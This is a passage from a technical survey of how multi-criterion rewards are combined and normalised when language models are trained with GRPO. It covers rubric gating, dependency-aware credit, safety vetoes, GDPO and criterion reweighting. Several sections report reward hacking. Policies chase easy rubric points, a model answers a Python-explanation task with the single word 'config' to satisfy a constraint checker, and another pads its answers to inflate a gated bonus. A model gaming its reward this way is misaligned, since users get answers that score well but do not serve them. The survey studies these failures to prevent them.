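Two changes to the combining rule recovered 32% and 38% of the lost appropriateness, with the wording of every criterion unchanged. In the first, the judge gave points for a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. The second was implicit aggregation, one rating for the whole rubric, which also did best in *Rubrics as Rewards*. The combining rule therefore explains a substantial part of the decline, but most of the loss remained. Keeping the sum and adding one criterion, that the answer stay in scope and suit the user, raised appropriateness to 34.2, so a gap in the rubric could account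 for some of the same loss.

### How ProRubric ties criteria together

ProRubric, the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes, turns each rubric into two to five groups before training starts. For a medical question these might cover recognising an emergency, listing possible causes and explaining which examinations to expect. Let qᵢ be 1 if an answer meets a desired criterion or avoids a penalised one, and 0 otherwise. The score of group k is the product of the q values in it, so a single 0 makes the whole group 0. The group's weight Wₖ is the sum of its criteria's weights, counting negative ones as positive, and the reward is

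R = (W₁s₁ + … + W_K s_K) / (W₁ + … + W_K)

where s₁ to s_K are the group scores.

Gating a group of criteria, so that the policy gets their combined reward only when it meets all of them, changes which criteria it gains most from improving on. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, which the policy meets independently with probabilities of 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Under a weighted sum, the same small increase in any of these probabilities adds the same expected reward, which we can call 1. Under the gate, that increase adds 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 for the hard criterion and 3 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.81 for each easy one, so the policy gains three times as much from improving on the hard criterion. But if it almost never meets the hard criterion, improving on the easy ones adds almost nothing, and the policy rarely gets any reward from the group.

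A language model rewrites each group of criteria as a short description that ends with a *failure clause*, a condition that cancels the group's points whatever else the answer contains. The judge reads the description and returns one verdict, so in practice no program multiplies the marks. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, the model turned 32 criteria into four groups. An answer gets no points for the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

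That group has 59 of the 233 points, and the group on possible causes has 118. An answer that misses the emergency and satisfies the other three groups would still earn 174/233, or 0.75. Although criteria within a group can no longer make up for one another, a high score in one group can still make up for a low score in another. The researchers say this is why ProRubric's answers still averaged 9,800 characters and scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

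They also varied the method to see which parts mattered. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. Giving partial credit for each group produced 36.3, so there is no sign that groups have to be all or nothing. Merging everything into one group produced 36.9, but coverage fell to 33.5. In that version, all the rollouts got the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled rollout groups, so GRPO had nothing to learn from those groups.

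In medicine, the case for using ProRubric instead of a single score for the whole rubric is weak. The single score did as well with the smaller model and slightly better with the larger one (47.6 against 45.8), and it didn't require rewriting the rubric. ProRubric's advantage is that an auditor can see which group an answer failed.

Combining ProRubric with a moderate penalty for moving away from the reference model looks more promising. With the penalty's weight, β, at 0.01, ProRubric scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. At β = 0.04, ProRubric led by 4.3 points, less than the lead of at least 5 that the researchers had predicted before testing.

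### Science, dialogue and writing

The same researchers trained separate policies for three other subjects. They compared these policies by having DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade answers to 200 prompts per subject on four general criteria: answering the main request first, adapting to the user's situation, leaving out padding, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

| Subject | Untrained score | Change after training on the sum | Change after training with ProRubric |
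|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

A weighted sum improved writing considerably, so it does not always make answers worse. The researchers do not establish why, but they suggest that policies trained on writing may work extra material into the text instead of appending it as other policies do.

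In dialogue, grouping the original criteria or scoring the whole rubric at once did about as well as ProRubric, which supports the view that the weighted sum caused the harm. The support is weaker in science, where neither change recovered more than 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so rewriting the criteria also mattered. Science rubrics often require a specific derivation, which an answer can't provide just by mentioning a term.

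For some tasks, the policy should collect as many points as it can. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage of the research literature, the smaller model scored 62.9 after training on the weighted sum and 61.1 after training with ProRubric. If a reader wants every known method listed, a policy that has learned to summarise the main ones will leave some out.

AI judges produced all the appropriateness scores. On one measure of agreement with physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65, but on complex responses it scored 0.45 against 0.57. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote ProRubric's groups. A judge from another family, GPT-5.6-luna, also ranked the untrained model first and the sum last, but it scored ProRubric (20.3) slightly below both the grouped original criteria (22.4) and the single score (21.6). So the decline under the sum is better established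 than ProRubric's lead over simpler remedies. The experiments used only 4- and 8-billion-parameter policies, so it is also unclear whether a stronger model, which gets the hard decision right more often, would drift as far towards easy points.

Ordinary fine-tuning did better in medicine than any of these rewards. When the researchers trained the smaller model to imitate RubricHub's published answers, each of which had the highest rubric score of six candidates, its appropriateness score rose to 66.3 and its HealthBench score matched ProRubric's. Imitation lowered scores in other subjects more than the rewards did, including a 12-point drop on GPQA-Diamond for the larger model. Even so, a developer who has good example answers may not need to choose a combining rule.

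### Discounting credit that depends on another criterion

Whoever designs a gate must decide which requirement the other points depend on. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds these dependencies into the reward. For instance, credit for using evidence makes little sense if the facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer should apply only if the answer gives medical advice. A weighted sum counts the credit and the penalty whether or not these conditions hold. Lv and colleagues call this *false credit propagation*, and it can happen even when the judge marks every criterion correctly.

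Their method, GEAR, adds a graph to each rubric before training, with links from conditions to the criteria that depend on them. Each link has a *retention factor* λ, the share of a criterion's score that survives when its condition fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 if the criterion doesn't apply at all without the condition. If pᵢ is the judge's score for criterion i, the adjusted score is

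qᵢ = pᵢ × [qⱼ + (1 − qⱼ)λⱼᵢ] × …

with one bracket for each condition j. The reward is the usual weighted sum, with each q in place of p. Setting every λ to 1 gives back the ordinary sum. Setting λ to 0, with yes-or-no verdicts, gives a hard gate.

If the tests are a strong prerequisite for the rubric score and the rating, this rule leaves the totals for date-range answers A and C unchanged. B keeps a fifth of its other points and gets 0.2 × 1.89 = 0.38, and D gets 0.11. Their advantages are −0.84 and −1.13, so the update discourages both, but B less than D. When all the rollouts fail the tests, every total shrinks by the same factor, so GRPO computes the same advantages as under a plain sum.

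Lv and colleagues trained two policies with GRPO and tested them on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The figures are averages over all three.

| Combining rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The hard gate did worse than the sum on all three benchmarks with both models, although it used the same graph as GEAR. Lv and colleagues suggest that it discards valid credit when the judge makes mistakes. For example, if a judge recognises each met criterion with a probability of 0.9 and its errors are independent, a perfect answer passes a chain of seven criteria only 48% of the time. On human-labelled cases, GEAR kept 65% of the credit whose conditions held, while the hard gate kept 23%.

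This seems to contradict *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, where all-or-nothing groups beat the sum, but the two hard rules use the judge differently. In that paper, the judge reads all of a group's criteria together and gives one verdict, so the errors don't multiply in the same way. The benchmarks differ too. Lv and colleagues measured rubric scores and did not test their policies on held-out criteria like those that revealed the decline in medicine. However, in a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, people preferred GEAR's answer to the sum's in 73% of the pairs that were not ties, which is some evidence that the gain extends beyond the rubric.

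This method works only if the links are right. When they were randomly rearranged, the score on the medical benchmark fell to 55.8, below the plain sum's 56.7. Two annotators checked 180 links and accepted 92% of them, but they did not look for missing links. A simpler fix is to write each condition into the text of the criterion and then add the scores as usual, which achieved a little over half of GEAR's improvement. This may be the better choice for a team that already maintains its rubrics by hand.

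### A judge's bonus after the verifier

The opposite mistake is to reward only what a program can check. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained models on requests with checkable constraints, such as ending every sentence with an emoji. Across five model configurations, a verifier-only reward raised the average constraint score from 26.98 to 44.93, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rating of answer quality, on a scale of 1 to 10, fell from 4.51 to 2.96. When asked to explain a Python function without repeating any word more than five times, one trained model answered "config", which met the constraint without explaining the function.

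The reward therefore needs a measure of quality as well. Yoon and colleagues tested one design that adds a judge's rating behind a gate:

R = v + 0.1 if v > 0 and the rating exceeds a threshold; otherwise R = v

Here v is the share of constraints that the answer meets, and the threshold is the judge's average rating on the training data. Each prompt had at most five constraints, so meeting one more raises v by at least 0.2. The bonus never outweighs that increase, so it mainly separates answers that meet the same number of constraints. The gate is loose, since meeting one constraint out of five is enough to open it.

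| Policy | Source of the bonus | Constraint score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | The policy's original version as judge | 28.11 | 4.64 |
| Tülu 3 8B | Stronger judge | 26.89 | 5.43 |
| Tülu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.78 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | The policy's original version as judge | 39.33 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | Stronger judge | 41.00 | 5.32 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | CALIF | 43.33 | 4.95 |

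A small bonus was enough to prevent the collapse into one-word answers, and using a stronger model as the judge led to better quality than using the policy's own original version. These quality scores are somewhat biased towards the judge bonus, because the training judges used the same grading instructions as the final evaluation.

CALIF, the method Yoon and colleagues propose, uses the original model's probabilities instead of a judge. It measures how probable an answer is under that model, given the request without the constraints. Before training, the original model generates two reference answers to each prompt, one with the constraints and one without. An answer earns the bonus if its average log-probability per token lies between those of the two references. If its average is above both, it gets no reward at all. Averaged over all five configurations, CALIF kept quality at 4.59 and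 raised the constraint score to 34.64, a gain less than half that of the verifier-only reward.

That upper limit exists because a model can exploit a gated bonus. In one run, a 1.7-billion-parameter model got a larger bonus for more probable answers, as long as the answer met at least one constraint. It learned to write long, repetitive text. Answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality dropped from 3.98 to 1.91, below the 2.16 from the verifier-only reward. A gate prevents a high second score from compensating for failure on the first, but it doesn't stop the model from inflating the second score once it passes the gate.

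### Safety as one score among several

Safety is the clearest candidate for a gate, because a kind tone can't make up for advice that puts someone in danger. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to talk with a simulated dementia patient over several turns. One AI judge scored progress on the care task, respect for the patient and the patient's final state. A safety judge flagged four kinds of serious violation, including permitting something unsafe and using coercion that made the patient more upset.

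When all of these scores went into a single reward under GRPO, 11.5% of the test conversations contained a violation, little better than the 14.1% after supervised fine-tuning alone. GDPO reduced that to 7.6%. The researchers then took safety out of the sum and made it a veto:

A = performance advantage, if the conversation is safe; A = −λ, if it contains a violation

Adding only this veto to GDPO cut violations to 2.8% of conversations, while care quality fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full method also rewards each turn that calms the patient and replaces standardised scores with ranks. It had violations in 2.1% of conversations and a care quality of 0.82. Removing the veto from the full method left care quality equally good but raised violations to 6.8%. In this setting, nearly all of the safety gain came from the veto, and the other changes made up for the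 small loss in quality it caused.

When this rule is applied matters as much as how strict it is. A gate sets the reward to 0 before GRPO compares the rollouts in a group, so if they all fail, all the advantages are 0. The veto is applied after the comparison, so if every conversation in a group contains a violation, each still gets −λ and the update makes all of them less likely.

Song and colleagues state that an unsafe conversation always gets a lower advantage than a safe one, but this is true only if λ is large enough. Their full method adds five ranked scores, each between −1 and 1, so a safe but otherwise terrible turn could get −5, and λ would have to be greater than 5 to guarantee the order. The rule also depends on the safety judge, because a missed violation goes unpenalized and a false alarm cancels the credit for everything good about a conversation.

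### What speaks for each rule

A weighted sum suits qualities that are useful separately. Someone who asks for a literature survey benefits from each additional finding, even if the answer leaves out another. The sum also lets the policy learn from almost every group, and a wrong mark on one criterion changes the total only by that criterion's weight. These advantages are strongest when the scores are about equally hard to raise. When one is much easier, better weights may not be enough, as the experiments with answer length and with medical rubrics both suggest.

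A gate is the better choice when one quality has no value without another, as with the speed of a program that prints the wrong result. It works best when it relies on an exact check that the policy passes fairly often. If an AI judge controls the gate, a wrong verdict can erase a good answer's whole reward, so a partial discount or one combined rating of the related criteria is preferable. For rare and serious harm, applying a veto after the group comparison helps because it still discourages the behaviour when every rollout in the group shows it.

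Developers can also combine partial credit with a gate. Liu and colleagues did this when they trained models to write code, paying for the share of tests passed and adding the length point only if the program passed all of them. For the date-range request, the same idea gives:

R = share of tests passed, if any test fails; R = 1 + rubric + rating, if all pass

If D's code passes three of the ten tests, the rewards are 1.96 for A, 0.90 for B, 2.27 for C and 0.30 for D, with advantages of +0.76, −0.57, +1.15 and −1.33. Working code always ranks first, and B's near miss ranks above D's code. If every rollout fails, the policy learns from the program that passed the most tests, regardless of its explanation. The engineer then has to make sure that a program can't pass several tests by printing a constant.

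## Turning the total into a policy update

When GRPO turns totals into advantages, subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation both change what the weights do.

Subtracting the mean determines which answers the update reinforces. With the rescaled rating and equal weights, B's broken code had an advantage of +0.34 because its total of 1.89 was above the group's mean of 1.66. D's very low total pulled the mean below B's. If the policy had sampled only A, B and C, the mean would have been 2.04 and the advantages −0.49, −0.90 and +1.39. The update would then have discouraged both B and A, even though A's code works.

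The weight on the tests therefore determines how much failing them lowers an answer's total reward, but not when the update starts to discourage that answer. In the group of four, B's advantage becomes negative only when the tests weigh more than about 1.46, while in the group of three a weight of 0.78 is enough.

### When only one score varies

Suppose that for another prompt all four rollouts pass their tests and earn the same rubric score. Only the rescaled ratings differ, at 0.70, 0.72, 0.71 and 0.69. Let w be the weight on the rating. The tests and the rubric add the same amount to every total, so subtracting the mean removes them. The second rollout then lies w × 0.015 above the mean, the group's standard deviation is w × 0.0112, and its advantage is

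(w × 0.015) / (w × 0.0112) = 1.34

The weight cancels, so the four advantages are −0.45, +1.34, +0.45 and −1.34 for any positive w. In the date-range example, ratings of 9 and 4 out of 10 gave +1.39 and −1.39 when the rating was the only score, so under GRPO a gap of three hundredths produces almost the same spread in advantages as a gap of five points. Cutting the rating's weight from 1 to 0.1 does almost nothing to limit the judge's influence on this prompt.

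The weight still affects the advantage slightly, because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 0.0001, as in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026), the highest advantage is 1.33 at a weight of 1, 1.23 at 0.1 and 0.71 at 0.01.

Whole-number ratings have the same problem. If 15 of 16 working programs are rated 7 and one is rated 8, the one rated 8 gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as a single correct program among 15 failures.

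The weight matters again when another score varies. If the second of the four rollouts fails its tests, the advantages at equal weights become +0.58, −1.73, +0.60 and +0.55. The 0.02 gap between the last two ratings now produces a difference of 0.05 in advantage, compared with 1.79 when all four rollouts passed.

As the policy improves, more groups contain only passing rollouts. At a pass rate of 99%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no failure. For those groups, the rubric and the judge determine the whole update, even if the team weighted the tests heavily to give them priority. *SAW* (2026) shows a similar shift in a tool-calling run with equal weights, where the correctness reward levelled off early while the format reward kept changing.

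Such updates can be useful, since the policy should learn to prefer the better explained of two working programs. They do harm when the remaining differences are mostly noise in the judge's ratings. *RAGEN-2* (2026), which studies how reasoning breaks down as language-model agents are trained, derives a lower bound on the error in GRPO's update for a prompt. Other things being equal, the bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The four near-tied ratings have about 1/320 of the variance of the ratings in the date-range example, so the bound would be about 320 times as high.

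*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation, arguing that this adapts the step size to each prompt. Without the division, a prompt whose rewards differ only slightly would barely change the policy, even if those differences were real.

Groups whose totals are all equal still provide no learning signal, but adding a judge's rating to a pass-or-fail score makes such groups rare. Partial credit also makes them rare, and Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) use it for that purpose in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*. However, fewer exact ties can mean more near-ties, and GRPO scales up the small differences between their totals.

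DAPO, a variant of GRPO, skips prompts whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect. A team with a combined reward has to define "correct" for this rule. If it means passing the tests, the rule removes the near-ties among working programs, but the policy can no longer learn from easy prompts how to explain its code. If the team skips only groups with equal totals, it will skip very few.

### GDPO and the loss of distinctions

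Leaving out the division by the standard deviation would preserve the weights. The near-tied ratings would then have advantages between −0.015w and +0.015w, so a smaller w would mean a smaller update. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses GRPO in this form. Liu and colleagues note that this form is meant to reduce a bias related to question difficulty, and they tested it against their own method, GDPO.

They had a different objection to GRPO, which is that adding the scores first discards information. Take two rollouts and two pass-or-fail scores worth 1 point each:

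| Totals | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| 0 and 2 | −1, +1 | −1, +1 | −2, +2 |
| 1 and 2 | −1, +1 | −0.5, +0.5 | −1, +1 |
| Equal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Liu and colleagues divide by G − 1 when computing the standard deviation, so they get 0.71 and 1.41 instead of 1 and 2. Under GRPO, a rollout that beats the other one in its group on both scores gets the same advantage as a rollout that wins on only one. Liu and colleagues call this a collapse of distinct reward combinations into identical advantages.

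GDPO normalises each score within the group before adding. If Aₖ is a rollout's advantage on score k alone, GDPO computes

S = w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … + wₙAₙ

for every rollout. It then subtracts the mean of S over the whole training batch and divides by its standard deviation over the batch, so that adding more scores does not make the updates larger. The mean is already zero, because each Aₖ averages zero within its group. The batch step therefore rescales the advantages without changing their signs or their order. The separate normalisation resembles the earlier remedy from Ichihara and colleagues.

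Normalising each score separately doesn't recover every distinction lost in the total. Liu and colleagues describe three rollouts, two of which earn a point only on the first score and one only on the second. All three totals are 1, so GRPO's advantages are zero. With equal weights, GDPO's advantages are also zero, although Liu and colleagues write that they would not be. The first score gives +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41, and the second gives −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so the sum is zero for each rollout.

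GDPO can distinguish between some rollouts with equal totals if more rollouts earn one score than another. Suppose one of four rollouts earns only the first point, two earn only the second, and the last earns neither. The first three all have a total of 1, but GDPO gives +0.73 to the rollout with the rarer point and +0.42 to each of the two with the more common one.

Liu and colleagues tested the methods by training two small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. They scored format as 0 or 1 and correctness from −3 to 3, with correctness depending on whether the model chose the right tool, parameter names and values. The figures are averages of five runs on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool use.

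| | Accuracy, 1.5B | Correct format, 1.5B | Accuracy, 3B | Correct format, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO led by 0.6 to 4.3 percentage points. Part of that lead may come from a difference in scale, since the correctness score had six times the range of the format score and GDPO removes such differences. Rescaling the scores before adding them could also have removed this difference.

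Without the division, the 1.5-billion-parameter model never learned the format, and Liu and colleagues conclude that leaving it out can make training unstable. The cancellation of weights suggests a more specific reason. When all the rollouts in a group make equally good tool calls, ordinary GRPO scales up their differences in format to the size that differences in correctness would have. Without the division, the format differences stay small compared with differences in correctness, which can reach 6 points. The division can therefore help a policy learn a score with a small range, even though it also magnifies a judge's noise.

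### Are equal totals a fault?

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) extend the objection to continuous scores in *BalCapRL*. They trained models to caption images, with rewards for correct statements, coverage of a reference caption and good language. They prove that when the scores of the other rollouts in a group are fixed, a rollout's advantage under GRPO depends only on its total. Infinitely many combinations of scores therefore give the same advantage.

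In the date-range example, a failing program with a perfect rubric score and a rating of 10 has a total of 2. A working program with a rubric score of 0.5 and a rescaled rating of 0.5 also has a total of 2. GRPO gives both programs the same advantage if the other rollouts are the same.

Whether this is a fault depends on how the team chose its weights. If the team decided that passing the test suite is worth half the rubric plus half the rating scale, the two answers are equally good by its own standard and should get equal advantages. If the weights are only defaults, the team has no reason to want the tie. Normalising each score separately also reduces each rollout to a single number, so it produces ties too, but between different combinations of scores.

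### GDPO on the four answers

For A to D, the separate advantages are the ones that each score gave by itself. With all weights at 1, they add up as follows, before the batch step:

| Rollout | Tests | Rubric | Rating | GDPO | GRPO on the rescaled sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.00 | −0.51 | −0.28 | +0.22 | +0.44 |
| B | −1.00 | +1.52 | +1.39 | +1.91 | +0.34 |
| C | +1.00 | +0.17 | +0.28 | +1.45 | +0.91 |
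| D | −1.00 | −1.18 | −1.39 | −3.57 | −1.69 |

B, whose code doesn't work, moves from third place to first because its high rubric and judge scores together outweigh its test result. A now ranks ahead of B only if the test weight is above 1.85, and B's advantage turns negative only above 2.91. Under the ordinary sum, the thresholds were 0.93 and 1.46.

GDPO does correct one mistake. The result is the same whether the engineer passes in the raw 1-to-10 rating or the rescaled one, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the units. But it also removes any exchange rate that the engineer chose on purpose. Olaleye and colleagues show that GDPO in effect gives each score a weight of

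wₖ / σₖ

where σₖ is the score's standard deviation among the rollouts for that prompt. In the example, σ is 0.50 for the tests, 0.30 for the rubric and 0.20 for the rescaled rating. Three equal weights of 1 therefore become 2.0, 3.4 and 5.0, so a change across the whole rating scale counts two and a half times as much as passing the tests. The rating gets the largest multiplier because it varies least in this group. The tests' share of the variance falls from 51% to 18%. On the next prompt all these numbers will be different.

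Near-ties become a bigger problem too. Under GRPO, a small difference in ratings grows to full size only if the other scores tie. GDPO enlarges it in every group. In the earlier case, where one of four near-tied rollouts fails its tests, the two methods give:

| Tests | Rating | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass | 0.70 | +0.58 | +0.13 |
| fail | 0.72 | −1.73 | −0.39 |
| pass | 0.71 | +0.60 | +1.02 |
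| pass | 0.69 | +0.55 | −0.76 |

Under GDPO, the failing program ranks above a working one because of a 0.03 difference in rating.

Pass-or-fail scores can also gain too much weight when nearly every rollout passes. Suppose that 8 of 16 rollouts pass the tests and 15 have the right format. Under GDPO, failing the tests lowers a rollout's combined score by 2.00, and getting the format wrong lowers it by 4.13. A rollout that passes the tests but has the wrong format gets −2.87, while one that fails the tests but has the right format gets −0.74. The imbalance can't get this large in groups of four, because the standard deviations of two pass-or-fail scores then differ by at most 15%. Olaleye and colleagues, who used groups of that size, conclude that the reweighting matters mainly for continuous scores. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, construct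 a case with continuous scores in which format is nearly perfect across the group and GDPO ranks a less correct rollout above a more correct one.

### How GDPO has done in other experiments

Several groups have adopted GDPO for new tasks. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, uses it to keep high-variance scores from dominating the sum. Ye and colleagues report better captions than with GRPO. In *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026) report about 2% higher average accuracy on questions about images.

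Teams that used GDPO as a baseline for their own methods found less consistent results. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on a weighted sum of seven scores for Python programs. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on correctness and brevity in mathematics. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 base models on the same two goals. The table gives average accuracy on each team's own set of benchmarks.

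| Task and policy | Untrained | GRPO on the sum | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Mathematics, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 47.8% | 33.2% | 42.6% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.8% | 39.0% | 13.4% |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.3% | 46.3% | 14.7% |

On code, the two methods also performed about equally with the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter models. In Wang and colleagues' runs, GDPO did far better than GRPO, but neither matched the untrained model, partly because training shortened the average answer from 2,212 tokens to 834 under GRPO and 487 under GDPO.

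GDPO did very badly in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. The larger model learned to keep practically every answer within the length limit but lost more than half its accuracy. With the ordinary sum, 98.7% of answers also stayed within the limit, so GDPO barely improved compliance.

Jiang and colleagues also tried adding separately normalised advantages without the batch step. The smaller model then scored 38.8%, about the same as with the ordinary sum, which suggests that the batch step had hurt performance. This may happen because many groups have no variance on any score. If nine groups in ten contribute only zeros, the standard deviation over the batch shrinks, and dividing by it makes the remaining advantages about three times as large. However, Liu and colleagues found that training occasionally failed to converge without the batch step, so either choice can cause problems in some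 setups.

Olaleye and colleagues came closest to repeating the original tool-calling experiment. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and GDPO's modified version of the TRL library, though with different reward functions. They counted the secondary scores only if the accuracy score was above zero. With accuracy and format alone, GRPO and GDPO reached nearly the same training reward over seven seeds (0.986 and 0.985) and about the same accuracy score on new prompts (0.479 and 0.474). When they added a third score, for length, GDPO had higher training reward and higher accuracy on new prompts (0.446 against 0.397), though GRPO's results varied widely between seeds. With four scores, GDPO again had the higher training reward, but GRPO was level or slightly ahead on new prompts, so the reward curves alone would have made GDPO look better than it was.

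Liu and colleagues' own results in mathematics and coding mostly favour GDPO, including the length experiments with and without a gate. The overall evidence supports trying it when the scores have units that can't be compared. A team that has carefully set the exchange rates between scores on fixed scales has good reason to normalise only the sum, because GDPO would change those rates on every prompt.

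### Filters, decorrelation and other denominators

In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that GDPO still lets opposing advantages cancel in its final sum. Their strict filter drops every rollout that is above average on one score and below average on another. In the date-range example, it would drop A and B and train only on C and D, whose scores are all above average or all below it. The method also scales down the update for prompts that lose many rollouts, here by half.

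A softer filter divides the absolute value of the summed advantage by the sum of the absolute values of its parts, and keeps the rollout if the ratio is high enough. The ratio is 0.22/1.78, or 0.12, for A and 1.91/3.91, or 0.49, for B. With a threshold of 0.3, the filter would discard A's working code and keep B's broken code, because B's two favourable scores are large and A's scores nearly cancel. *GD²PO* reports gains over GDPO in tool calling and in balancing helpfulness with safety, but in Wang and colleagues' mathematics runs the method scored 39.5%, three points below GDPO.

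*GPDPO* (2026) recovers some of what such a filter discards by comparing answers in pairs. One answer dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. C dominates A, and all three of the others dominate D. Only A–B and B–C have no winner, so four of the six pairs still provide a clear signal, including A–D and B–D. In one tool-calling run, GPDPO's average correctness reward late in training was 1.63, compared with 1.42 for GRPO and 1.40 for *GD²PO*.

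Olaleye and colleagues try to remove the double counting of correlated scores. Their method, WAS-PO, transforms the advantages so that they no longer correlate and applies the weights to the result. With two scores weighted a and b, where a is larger, the transformation gives the lighter score a negative weight whenever their correlation exceeds

2ab / (a² + b²)

Suppose the rubric has a weight of 1, the rating has a weight of 0.5, and the two correlate at 0.98, as they do among the four answers. That correlation is above the threshold of 0.80, and the weights on the normalised scores become +2.30 for the rubric and −1.23 for the rating. Among answers with the same rubric score, the update would then favour those the judge rates lower.

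This happened in a mathematics run where a format score correlated almost perfectly with correctness. The average format score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy kept rising. In tool calling with three scores, WAS-PO reached a higher training reward than GDPO on all seven seeds, but its accuracy on new prompts was no better. Olaleye and colleagues do not recommend WAS-PO for improving accuracy, and suggest merging scores that measure nearly the same thing or leaving them out of the transformation.

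CorrGRPO, a method from Hu and colleagues, keeps the weighted sum and changes only what GRPO divides it by. GRPO normally divides by the total's standard deviation. The total's variance is the sum of the covariances between every pair of scores, including each score's own variance, so a score with a large range dominates the standard deviation. CorrGRPO replaces each covariance with a correlation, which has no units. This scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so the scores keep the relative weights the engineer chose. On code, CorrGRPO had the highest average accuracy at all four model sizes, with 51.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

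CorrGRPO also restores the weight on near-ties. If only the ratings vary, the correlations sum to 1, and the four advantages are −0.005w, +0.015w, +0.005w and −0.015w. But the formula can break down when two scores are perfectly negatively correlated. For example, if every passing rollout is too long and every failing one is short enough, the correlations sum to zero and only the small stabilising constant remains in the denominator. The advantages then become very large unless the two weights are equal, so a developer who uses the formula should set a minimum value for the denominator.

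## Changing the weights during training

A weight can affect training only if the score it applies to varies within the group, whatever GRPO divides by. Many rubric scores don't vary, because every rollout meets the criterion or none does. *RuACT* (2026) counted these cases while a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on medical questions. In 122,768 pairings of a prompt with a criterion, every rollout met the criterion 36% of the time and none did 25% of the time, so 61% of the pairings gave the policy no training signal. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that 52% to 80% of criteria got the same verdict across a whole group, depending on the model and dataset.

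The criteria that fail to separate rollouts change as the policy improves. *RARE* (2026), a method that revises rubrics during training on open-ended writing, counts the original criteria that have at some point given all eight rollouts full credit. This count rises faster late in training. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* that many important criteria do not separate rollouts, and that those that do don't necessarily have the largest human-assigned weights.

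Raising the weight of a criterion that every rollout meets or every rollout misses doesn't help. The criterion adds the same amount to every rollout's points, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the mean. The larger weight also increases the total by which the rubric score is divided, but this rescales every rollout's score equally, and GRPO cancels the rescaling when it divides by the standard deviation. Reweighting can therefore only shift influence among criteria that some rollouts meet and others miss.

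### Weights that follow the current rollouts

Suppose the policy writes eight answers to the date-range request. All eight show an example of use, so that criterion drops out. Seven describe the method correctly (2 points), four state the running time (1 point) and one covers empty input (1 point). Let p be the share of rollouts that meet a criterion and w its human points. Five methods set the new weight as follows:

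- DIVA, from Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Work*, uses the variance, which is p(1 − p) for yes-or-no marks.
- POW3R, from Tyagi and colleagues, uses w × α. The multiplier is α = (1 − λ) + λg/ḡ, where g = √(p(1 − p)), ḡ is the average of g in the criterion's category, weighted by points, and λ sets the strength of the adjustment. Fixed bounds limit α, which moves gradually from one epoch to the next.
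- *CompoWorld* (2026) uses λ + (1 − p), so a criterion counts more the more often the policy misses it.
- Focal Reward, from Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, uses w × (1 − P)^γ, with γ = 2 in the main experiments. P is the average score on the criterion as a share of the maximum, with better rollouts counting more.
- *SAW* uses the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is √((1 − p)/p) for yes-or-no marks.

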